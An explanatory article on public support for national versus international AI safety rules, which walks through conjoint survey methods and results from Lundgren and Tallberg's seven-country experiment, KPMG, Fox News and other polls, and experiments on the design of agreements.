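# Public support for international and domestic AI safety measures

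## What is being compared, and how surveys measure it

AI safety measures are rules, limits and forms of oversight meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as required testing, licensing or a pause in development. A government can set them for its own country or agree on them with other governments. The companies that build the strongest AI models are mostly in the United States and China, and their products cross borders easily, so politicians and AI companies argue over whether national rules are enough. Pollsters and political scientists ask the public the same question. The answers depend on which measures respondents have in mind and on whether the survey asks them to choose between measures or judge each one separately.

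### Four kinds of measure

The simplest case is a domestic, or unilateral, measure, which one country takes whatever the others do. The Trump administration's accord with AI companies is a mild example. After meeting signatories on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

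A much stricter one is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set clear rules. These provisions would bind American developers even if China did nothing. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, but only to seek them, as the interviewer pointed out to Casar in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). So a respondent who likes this bill may favour acting alone, or may like the prospect of other countries following.

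A country can instead adopt a reciprocal measure, under which it tests, licenses or pauses AI only if named other countries do the same, and each country enforces the rule at home. The nearest proposal for AI came from seventeen Democratic senators, who asked President Trump in September 2026 to consider a mutual pause with China, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A mutual pause is a reciprocal measure if each side stops for as long as the other does, but it becomes an agreement once the two sign a text.

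The reciprocity condition is meant to address the fear of falling behind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes this and asks how large a lead would be enough. Qian reports that nobody in Washington had a clear answer. Reciprocal measures raise a similar practical problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as the other side doing its part.

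In an agreement among states, governments accept shared obligations and usually carry them out through their own laws and agencies. U.S. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley have proposed a law that would direct the administration to negotiate such an agreement with China. The agreement would cover model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance, and would set up a crisis hotline, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that within days of that proposal, in late September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to something looser, a dialogue on "super intelligence," the administration's preferred name for AI in general.

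The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments described the result differently. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when they would come. The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. No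 text for the guardrails had been published as of early December 2026.

The fourth kind is an international body that can inspect, order or punish without asking each government for permission every time. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act of 2024 applies in every member state, and the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models. No worldwide body has comparable powers. Leaders of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies urged the UN Security Council to agree on global safety rules, a day after Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. On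 the day he met Xi he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

Trump could welcome guardrails with Xi and reject globalist regulation in the same week because the first is a deal between two governments and the second suggests an authority above them. Survey respondents can make the same distinction if the question allows it, but many questions don't. For example, the proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's (2026) seven-country experiment, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would regulate AI either "at the national level" or "at the international level", so respondents had to decide for themselves what form international regulation would take.

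### Acceptance, preference and legitimacy

Researchers give both practical and democratic reasons for studying public opinion on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, and that public opinion increasingly limits which AI rules elected officials can credibly pursue. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, warn that efforts which ignore public attitudes risk losing both legitimacy and effectiveness. The democratic argument is that surveys give a voice to people whom AI will affect and nobody has consulted, and it holds even if opinion has no effect on compliance. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, include this among their reasons for studying attitudes, but note that surveys are a limited form of participation.

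Other political scientists expect public opinion to have little effect on policy. The best-known evidence is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared public opinion on 1,779 American policy questions with what Congress and the president then did. After accounting for the wishes of the wealthy and of organised interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Their data end in 2002 and do not cover AI, but the Sanders–Casar bill seems to fit their finding so far. Casar cites a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans backed an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. Yet the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

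That 70% measures acceptance, meaning willingness to support or tolerate a measure when the survey presents it by itself. It doesn't show whether the same people would prefer a treaty. To find that out, a survey has to measure preference by asking respondents to choose between two measures.

Two measures can each have broad support even when people split almost evenly on which they prefer. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people about a national testing rule and an international one, 65 support both, 15 support only the national rule, 15 support only the international rule and 5 support neither. Each rule therefore has 80% support. If everyone must choose one, those who support only one rule choose that rule. The 65 who support both split 34 to 31 in favor of the international rule, and the 5 who support neither split 3 to 2 the same way. The result is 52 for the international rule and 48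 for the national one.

A newspaper could truthfully print "most people prefer international AI rules" above these figures, and a reader might conclude that a national rule would be unpopular. It would have 80% support. Among the 52 who chose the international rule, 34 would be content with the national one. The 52 to 48 split is useful to a government that really can have only one of the two. For a government that wants to know whether it can go ahead with a national rule while talks drag on, the 80% is the better number. (The arithmetic also sets a floor. If 80 of 100 people support each rule, at least 60 must support both, however the answers fall.)

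Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to make and enforce rules, including rules one dislikes. A person can want every large model tested and still deny that foreign inspectors have the right to do it. Survey questions seldom measure this belief directly. They usually measure confidence in an institution, which also depends on how competent people think it is. Dreksler and colleagues report British polls from 2023 that suggest support for rules can far exceed confidence in the rule-maker. In one, 60% of respondents said that their government was doing too little to regulate AI. In another, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

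### How the experiments work

An ordinary poll can show that people who hear a measure described one way support it more than people who hear it described another way, but it can't show why, because the two groups may also differ in age, party or other respects. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads. Suppose 500 people read "the government should require safety tests for the strongest AI models" and another 500 read the same sentence with "provided that China does too" at the end. If 60% of the first group and 68% of the second agree, the estimated effect of the added words is eight points, with a margin of error of about six. This inference also assumes that the added words don't change readers' other beliefs, such as what the tests would cost, a condition that methodologists call information equivalence.

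Testing one phrase at a time is slow when a measure has many parts. A conjoint experiment, a method political scientists adopted from market research, varies several parts at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side, with each feature filled in at random by a computer, and pick one. Then they see another pair. In the four invented choices below, the proposals vary in level and in who checks compliance.

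| Choice | Proposal A | Proposal B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National, government checks | International, companies check | B |
| 2 | International, government checks | National, companies check | A |
| 3 | International, companies check | International, government checks | B |
| 4 | National, companies check | National, government checks | A |

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over the proposals' other features. Respondents chose three of the four international proposals (1B, 2A and 3B), so the marginal mean for "international" is 75%. They chose one of the four national proposals (4A), so the marginal mean for "national" is 25%. Four proposals have government checks and four have company checks. Respondents chose two of each, so both marginal means are 50%.

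The feature effect, which the literature calls the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the change in the chance that a proposal is chosen when one feature switches and the rest vary as before. Here, switching from national to international adds 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points, and switching from company to government checks adds nothing.

The marginal mean is 75%, even though the international proposal won both times it faced a national one, because the two proposals in choices 3 and 4 had the same level. In such pairs one proposal wins and the other loses, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. The same happens in real experiments. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the two proposals differed on any given feature in only about 57% of pairs, so even if every respondent always chose an international proposal over a national one, the gap between the two marginal means could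 not exceed about 57 points. A gap of 10 points in such a design means that respondents choose the favoured level about 59% of the time when the two proposals differ on that feature. Reading the 10 points as a referendum margin would therefore understate the preference.

When a feature has more than two versions, researchers must measure feature effects against a baseline version, which can make groups with the same support for a version look different. Suppose one group of respondents chooses national proposals 50% of the time, treaties 60% and a world agency 40%, while another group chooses them 40%, 60% and 50% of the time. Both groups choose treaties equally often, but the treaty effect, measured against national proposals, is 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. Researchers who compare countries or parties therefore often report marginal means.

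Many conjoint surveys also ask respondents to rate each proposal, say from 1 to 7, which measures both acceptance and preference among the same people. Ratings are harder to compare across countries because some publics rate everything higher. Forced choices remove that difference but introduce other biases. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, for example, picked the first-listed proposal 56% of the time. Randomisation corrects for this bias because every feature appears equally often in the first-listed proposal.

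It does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose four people in ten care above all about the level and want international rules, while the other six care above all about who does the checking and mildly prefer national rules. When two proposals differ in level, the four always choose the international one. The six decide by the checker if that differs too, which happens half the time, and in half of those cases the checker they prefer is in the international proposal. If the checker is the same, they choose the national proposal. The international proposal therefore wins 4 + 6 × ¼ = 5.5 choices in ten, although six people in ten would choose the national rule if everything else were equal. A positive feature effect combines how many people want something with how much they want it, so it can't by itself establish what a majority would vote for.

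## Choosing between national and international rules

Researchers have to make people choose between national and international rules to learn which they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in five of the countries leaned towards international rules, Americans split almost evenly, and Chinese respondents leaned towards national rules, but none of these preferences was strong. In most of the countries, people cared a good deal more about the rules' purpose than about how many governments had agreed to them.

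### What respondents saw

The survey company Dynata recruited just over 2,000 people in each country from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read that countries were discussing how to regulate AI and that the proposals differed in three ways. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either "government authorities" or "technology firms" would develop it. It would regulate AI at either the "national level" or the "international level". The introduction described national rules as "set nationally by each country" and international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries".

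A computer randomly drew two of the eight possible proposals, and the respondent picked one and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Everyone did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each topic, respondents saw a short text on benefits and worries, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. In all, they judged 256,302 proposals.

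The phrase "set nationally by each country" suggests that other countries will have rules too, so choosing the national option doesn't mean supporting action by one country alone. Some respondents also saw an international proposal that technology firms would develop, although the introduction had described international rules as something countries agree on. They could have pictured anything from an industry standard to a treaty drafted by companies.

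### How much the international level adds

Respondents chose a proposal 2.9 percentage points more often when it was international than when it was national, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. Changing the purpose from innovation to safety added 12.5 points. Putting government authorities in charge instead of technology firms added 2.9 points.

These figures slightly understate the preferences because the two proposals in many pairs shared the feature being compared. Dividing 2.9 by 0.57, the share of pairs that differed in level, gives a gap of about 5 points. So when one proposal was national and the other international, respondents picked the international one about 52.6% of the time. When the two differed in purpose, respondents picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

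The international effect was 5.0 points for AI in warfare, 2.2 for AI in the workplace and 1.6 for AI in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, plausibly, that this is because the effects on other countries are most obvious in war. But their introduction to the warfare question may also have contributed, because it mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, while the introductions to the workplace and policing questions didn't mention other countries.

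Respondents were supposed to see the three topics in random order. The researchers tested whether the order mattered, but their results look wrong because they match the differences between topics. They report that the preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the third block than in the first, and 0.6 points weaker in the second. The international effect is also 2.8 points higher for warfare than for the workplace, and 0.6 points lower for policing. The four figures for purpose and developer match the differences between topics in the same way, to the third decimal. If the 2.8-point order effect were real, it would suggest that people come to favor international rules more as they work through a questionnaire, or just get tired.

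Six matches can't be a coincidence, so the test almost certainly compared the topics a second time, in questionnaire order, and can't show whether order mattered. A worse possibility is that everyone saw the workplace first and warfare last, in which case some of the extra support for international rules on warfare could come from warfare coming last.

### Differences between countries

The table gives the three feature effects for each country in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

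| Country | International instead of national | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 (± 3.1) | +14.2 | −3.0 |
| India | +5.4 (± 2.8) | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| Brazil | +4.6 (± 1.6) | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 (± 1.3) | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 (± 2.9) | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (± 1.3) | +16.8 | +2.8 |
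| China | −4.0 (± 1.3) | +1.3 | +10.5 |

The order of the top five means little because their margins of error overlap, and Britain's figure isn't clearly different from the American one. Still, the data indicate that people in South Africa, India, Brazil and Germany lean towards international rules, people in China lean away from them, and Americans are close to indifferent. In India and China, whether rules were national or international mattered more than their purpose, but in the other five countries safety mattered far more. Lundgren and Tallberg link the American and Chinese results to the two countries' positions as the leading AI powers.

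The margins of error for Britain, India and South Africa are wide because Dynata's panels in those countries include few people with little schooling. In Britain, only 3% of respondents, about 60 people, were in the lowest education group. To make the sample resemble the population, Dynata gave some respondents a weight of more than 16, so a few dozen answers can change the national figure. The researchers also ran the analysis without weights and got results in the same direction, some slightly larger.

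The 2.9-point average depends on which countries are in the sample, since each counts about equally. The five countries other than China and the United States average 4.9 points. Weighting countries by population lowers the effect to a little over one point, because India and China largely cancel each other out. The results therefore fairly support saying that citizens prefer international rules across the seven national samples, but they are weak support for saying so about people worldwide.

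In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered US voters, 51% said their country should coordinate with others on AI regulation and 49% said it should act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The experiment's American result, converted in the same way as before, is almost the same, at 50.3% to 49.7%, although the two surveys were quite different and five months apart.

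### Differences between groups

Before making their choices, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed showed a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference either way. The second result is less obvious, since people who object to giving up sovereignty might have been expected to insist on national rules.

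People who trusted the United Nations more than the median respondent did were slightly more supportive of international rules. The researchers predicted the sovereignty result before collecting data, but they did not predict the United Nations result, so that result needs more caution.

Left-right position made little difference in the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, who measured it with three economic questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and whether governments or individuals should provide for people. They didn't ask about party, which mattered a lot in the Fox News poll. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, and independents split 50 to 50. Both results are probably right. The even split among Americans overall comes from two opposing groups of about the same size, and economic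 views averaged over seven countries are a poor guide to which group an American belongs to.

The researchers also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes and held professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. The international effect was 1.5 points larger among the elite, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps were wider for the other two features. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. If officials and their advisers resemble this group, they are more likely to misjudge how much the public cares about safety than how much it cares about international cooperation.

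### Which combinations win

The three effects are roughly additive, so the published coefficients can be used to predict how often respondents would choose each of the eight proposals. Respondents chose national, government-developed proposals to promote innovation 43.74% of the time. Changing the goal from innovation to safety adds 12.51 percentage points, making the proposal international adds 2.92, and having technology firms develop it instead of government subtracts 2.86.

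For an international safety rule that governments develop, the sum is 0.4374 + 0.1251 + 0.0292 = 0.592. The sum is 0.563 for the same rule at national level and 0.467 for an international rule that governments develop to promote innovation. The table gives all eight sums as percentages. The American and Chinese results use those countries' own coefficients.

| Proposal | Seven countries | United States | China |
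|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 59.2 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| Safety, government, national | 56.3 | 59.6 | 57.9 |
| Safety, firms, international | 56.3 | 57.2 | 43.4 |
| Safety, firms, national | 53.4 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| Innovation, government, international | 46.7 | 43.2 | 52.6 |
| Innovation, firms, international | 43.8 | 40.4 | 42.1 |
| Innovation, government, national | 43.7 | 42.8 | 56.6 |
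| Innovation, firms, national | 40.9 | 40.0 | 46.2 |

A figure of 59.2 means that the proposal wins about 59 out of 100 contests against proposals drawn at random from the other seven, not that 59% of people support it.

In the seven-country column, every safety proposal beats every innovation proposal, because the effect of safety (12.5 points) is more than twice the combined effects of level and developer (5.8 points). So a national safety law is, on average, more popular than an international agreement to speed up AI. It would win about 58% of contests between the two if the features add up in single contests as they do on average. Making a safety rule international adds a little support, about as much as having government authorities rather than companies write it, which is why the two middle safety proposals tie.

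In China the four proposals that governments develop take the top four places, whatever they are for, and national ones come first.

### Are governments out of line with their publics?

From this, Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". In their comparison, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the most popular combination because it puts safety first, relies on public authority and binds many countries. United States policy comes closest to the least popular, since it stresses innovation, self-regulation by companies and national rules. In their view, China agrees with the public on the role of government but differs on whether rules should be national or international and, to some extent, on whether safety should come before innovation.

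Among American respondents, the combination that resembles American policy gets 40.0 and the European-style one gets 60.0. Safety accounts for 16.8 of those 20 points, government authority for 2.8, and the international level for 0.4. The Americans surveyed therefore object to the purpose of their country's policy but not to its being national. A domestic safety law could close almost the whole gap without a treaty.

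The argument about China fails on the choice between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points, so a Chinese policy that relied on them would match public opinion there. Such a policy looks out of line only when compared with the average of all seven countries, and no government is accountable to that average. The evidence for a gap on the purpose of the rules is also weak, because the Chinese preference for safety is 1.3 points and isn't statistically significant. China's policy may also not be national in the relevant sense, since Xi has called for coordination with the United States against AI's safety risks.

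Germany is the only EU member in the sample, and the European model scores about 65 there, against 35 for the American one. But German respondents read about rules that "many countries" agree on, which could have suggested the EU, the United Nations or something else. EU policy has changed since the survey. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, simplifies the AI Act and postpones several of its obligations for high-risk systems. American policy has also become harder to classify because of the White House's accord on external audits and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" with China.

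The researchers also argue that policies which depart from public preferences may meet more resistance. That is possible, but the experiment didn't measure resistance, and people may dislike a policy without ever writing to a legislator about it or changing their vote. The level of regulation moves choices by about 3 points, so it seems unlikely to provoke protests.

### What the experiment leaves out

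Respondents weren't told about the proposals' possible drawbacks: an international agreement might take years to negotiate, limit what their own government could do or delay useful products, and a national rule might drive companies abroad. Only the sovereignty question included a drawback of cooperation, and respondents who were unwilling to accept it showed hardly any preference for international rules. This suggests that a similar warning on each proposal would have narrowed the 2.9-point gap. A warning about companies leaving could have widened it.

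The international proposal also did not name the partner countries. "Many countries" could include or exclude China, and people's confidence in other governments varies widely. Across the 12 mostly middle-income countries in Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. A German and a South African who both chose the international proposal may have had different partners in mind.

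The proposals didn't mention compliance. An agreement that some countries break could leave the compliant members worse off than national rules would, because they would hold back while their rivals did not. Some respondents may have assumed that everyone would comply and others that nobody would, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two groups.

Respondents judged rules for software that replaces call-centre workers, for facial recognition and for attack drones. They didn't judge the measures that dominate the current argument, such as tests for the most capable models, a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, the field with the most obvious danger to other countries, so it might be stronger still for systems that could escape human control, but that is a guess the experiment can't confirm.

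About 61% of respondents passed an attention check, from 47% in India to nearly 72% in South Africa. The check looked like an ordinary question about news sources, but its text told people to tick only radio and TikTok. If everyone who failed had chosen at random, the effect among those who passed would have to be about 4.8 points to produce the average of 2.9. But when the researchers kept only those who passed, preferences were at most slightly stronger. The people who failed seem to have given the choices some thought, and the check was perhaps stricter than necessary.

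The date also matters, because December 2025 was nine months before AI safety became a leading political story. Social Europe dates the change to 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI systems might escape human control. Amodei then called for a deliberately slower pace, and leading AI executives asked for stronger safeguards, which Trump rejected. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Between 45% and 51% thought that development of more powerful AI should pause, and 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

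It is harder to tell whether the public had become more alarmed since the experiment. In a YouGov survey of nine countries from the summer of 2025, only 13% picked AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction, one percentage point fewer than picked the death of the bees (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026). But respondents could pick at most three causes, and people who put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic first may still think AI moderately dangerous. Public feeling about AI was also not uniformly negative in September 2026. Adults with positive feelings about it outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

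If public alarm about AI rose, people might demand stricter rules but remain about as divided over whether those rules should be national or international. In their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who see AI mainly as a risk with people who see it mainly as an opportunity. The worried group preferred safety over innovation much more strongly, but the two groups differed far less in their views on national and international rules. The comparison was between different people at one moment, though, and the same people might react differently after a real scare.

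### Why separate questions give larger numbers

Other surveys report far higher support for international regulation. The largest, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 76% agree that AI should be regulated by international law, and 69% that it should be regulated by "the government and/or existing regulators". Support is 71% for regulation shared by industry, government and regulators, 65% for regulation by industry, and 64% for a dedicated, independent AI regulator.

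Respondents rated each of the five options separately, so they could agree with all of them, and many evidently did. At least 45% must have agreed with both international law and government regulation, but we can't tell from the ratings which of the two they would choose. In the experiment, respondents had to choose, and they split about 53 to 47.

Respondents in the experiment also rated every proposal, which allows a comparison with the KPMG question. National proposals averaged 4.60 out of 7 and international ones 4.66, so the two barely differ and both are above the midpoint of 4. Even the least popular of the eight combinations averaged about 4.5. Although respondents lean slightly towards international rules when they must choose, on average they are content with either kind. They support regulation in general more strongly than any of the specific proposals, with an average rating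 of 5.28 for the statement that AI requires regulation.

Question wording also complicates the comparison. KPMG's respondents compared a legal instrument, "international law and regulation", with an institution, "the government and/or existing regulators". Someone who distrusts the current government could give the second item a lower rating and still want national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the level and the rule-maker separately, so dislike of governments doesn't affect their estimate for national rules in the same way. Agree-or-disagree items also tend to produce high figures because some people agree with almost anything, and KPMG counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. As 83% of its respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, many must have judged the national option without knowing what it was.

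The mix of countries matters too. International law was the most popular option in most of the 47 countries, but KPMG's country summaries point to exceptions in China and the United States. The summary for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that people expect industry and government to regulate together, with government oversight and an independent regulator. The American summary, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that people expect government regulation, joint regulation with industry and a role for existing regulators. International law is in neither list. China and the United States also differ from the others in the experiment, where they make up two of the seven samples, compared with two of the 47 countries in KPMG's survey.

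Still, at least 60% of people in each of the 47 countries, including China, agreed that international law should regulate AI. In the experiment, Chinese respondents chose a national proposal over an international one about 53.5% of the time. These results are compatible because people can accept international regulation while preferring national regulation. Supporters of either approach could therefore cite an accurate figure.

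Many polls ask only about domestic regulation or don't specify whether it would be national or international. In October 2026, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of American voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Social Europe reports a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority for generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. When English and colleagues asked people to choose between effective government regulation and free development, 78% in Britain, 71% in the United States and 59% in Germany chose regulation. None of these figures can be compared with support for international rules. For example, 74% of American voters want a domestic agency and 51% want to coordinate with other countries, but the 23-point gap doesn't show a preference for acting at home. Only the 51%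 comes from a question with two exclusive answers, and a voter can want both the agency and the coordination.

Results also vary between forced-choice questions. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The American result in the experiment, converted to the same kind of contest, is only about 52.5% to 47.5% for government over technology firms. The institute's question asked only who should lead, whereas the rule-maker was one of three features in the experiment, and respondents paid most attention to the rule's purpose. The institute's own figures for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two polls need not reflect any difference in opinion.

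Party differences also depend on the question. In the institute's poll, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to international coordination, but the widest party gap on any item was 11 points, on export controls. In the Fox News poll, where voters had to choose between coordinating and acting independently, the gap was about 20 points. Many Republicans probably object to coordination only when it means giving up their country's freedom to act independently, as it did in the Fox question.

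## What kind of international agreement people prefer

The Fox News question didn't specify what coordinating with other countries would involve, so voters could have imagined anything from a loose promise between two presidents to a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into a data center. Researchers avoid this problem by describing specific agreements, all of them international, that differ in how many countries join, who writes the rules, who enforces them and what they cover.

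### Two experiments on the design of agreements

Political scientists first studied these preferences in detail for climate policy. Each country pays for its own emission cuts while all countries share the benefit, so every government is tempted to leave the cuts to others. The best-known experiment is in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013). In the summer of 2012, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of invented climate agreements to 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and to 2,500 in the United States. Respondents saw four pairs, chose one agreement from each, and said on a scale from 1 to 10 how they would vote on both in a referendum.

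The agreements differed in the monthly cost to an average household, how countries divided the costs, the number of countries taking part (20, 80 or 160 of 192) and the share of world emissions those countries produced. They also differed in who monitored compliance and the size of the penalty for missing a target. The estimates below come from the working paper behind the article, Bechtel and Scheve (2012), *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*.

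The closest equivalent for AI is a conjoint experiment in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv. Between June and August 2024, the polling firm Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, which together account for over 75% of global investment in AI development. The experiment varied four features of proposals for governing AI internationally.

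| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of 195 |
| Who leads the writing | UN, EU, United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Area of AI | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or general risk |

That makes 480 possible agreements. The researchers presented their results in slides whose charts don't label the estimates with numbers, and no later paper with exact estimates seems to have appeared. The slides therefore show the direction of the main findings but not their exact sizes.

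The charts' scales limit how large these preferences can be. The marked values for marginal means run from 46% to 54% in Britain, from 45% to 55% in the United States and China, and from 40% to 55% in Germany and Japan. If an estimate had reached the next mark, the scale would have included it. The gap between the most and least popular version of a feature must therefore be under about 16 points in Britain and under 25 in Germany and Japan. The preferences are moderate, and no version of any feature won or lost nearly every time.

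### How many countries take part

People might want many members because they think a broad agreement works better or spreads the burden more fairly. With AI, they might also want to keep developers who dislike the rules from moving to a country outside the agreement. An agreement that 160 governments can sign is likely to take longer to negotiate and demand less of them, but respondents in both experiments were not told this.

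Gallego and colleagues report that broad participation was the most strongly preferred feature in the AI experiment. Climate agreements show the same pattern. Raising the membership from 20 countries to 80 made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, and raising it to 160 made them 15 points more likely. (Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a Stanford summary of the published article, attributes the 15 points to the step from 20 to 80, probably by mistake.) Each extra $10 a month in household costs made Americans about 1.7 points less likely to choose an agreement. Going from 20 to 160 members would offset nearly $90 a month in household costs, if the 15-point estimate for the four countries combined also holds for the United States.

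Bechtel and Scheve also tried to find out why the number of participating countries matters. Going from 20 to 160 countries raised support for an agreement by 20 points among people who already strongly supported climate cooperation, and by 9 points among those whose support was weak. This is consistent with a concern about effectiveness, because people who want emissions to fall have more reason to care whether an agreement will reduce them.

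The researchers measured fairness with a game in which respondents could win a gift card. Respondents said how much of the card they would give to another winner, depending on how much that person gave them, and the researchers would double every gift. People who matched the other player closely were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a climate agreement as people who hardly matched at all. These comparisons are between different kinds of people, so they can't prove what caused the preference, but they suggest it isn't just a liking for large numbers.

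For AI, which countries join may matter more than how many. An agreement among 160 of 195 countries could leave out the United States and China, and with them most of the companies that build the strongest models. In their work on climate policy, Bechtel and Scheve varied the share of emissions separately from the number of countries. A larger share raised support, though less clearly than a larger number of members did. The AI experiment did not vary anything similar, and respondents who chose 160 countries may well have assumed that the big AI powers were among them.

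An agreement that many countries support can still lack major military powers. More than a hundred countries support a ban on weapons that fire without a human decision, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of a University of Maryland survey. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel don't. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, suggests that if the United States and China adopted an agreement, other states would have a strong incentive to sign. A survey that asks about agreements among 40 or 160 unnamed countries can't show whether people would prefer one between two named countries.

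### Who writes the rules

Gallego and colleagues expected people to judge an agreement's legitimacy partly by who wrote it. People might see the UN, the EU or a group of developing countries as standing for principles or for weaker states, but suspect the United States and China of writing rules to suit themselves. Respondents across the six countries preferred the UN to lead. If that is true of Americans and Chinese separately, neither public put its own government first.

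This result may not be a reason for a government to take its AI diplomacy to the UN, because "leads" is vague. It could mean that UN officials draft the text, or only that the talks take place under UN auspices. Respondents may also have preferred the UN only because the list offered nothing less political. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should decide how expert-level and superhuman AI develop. International scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations ranked highest, and technology companies ranked fourth. None of the five leaders in the AI experiment was a scientific body.

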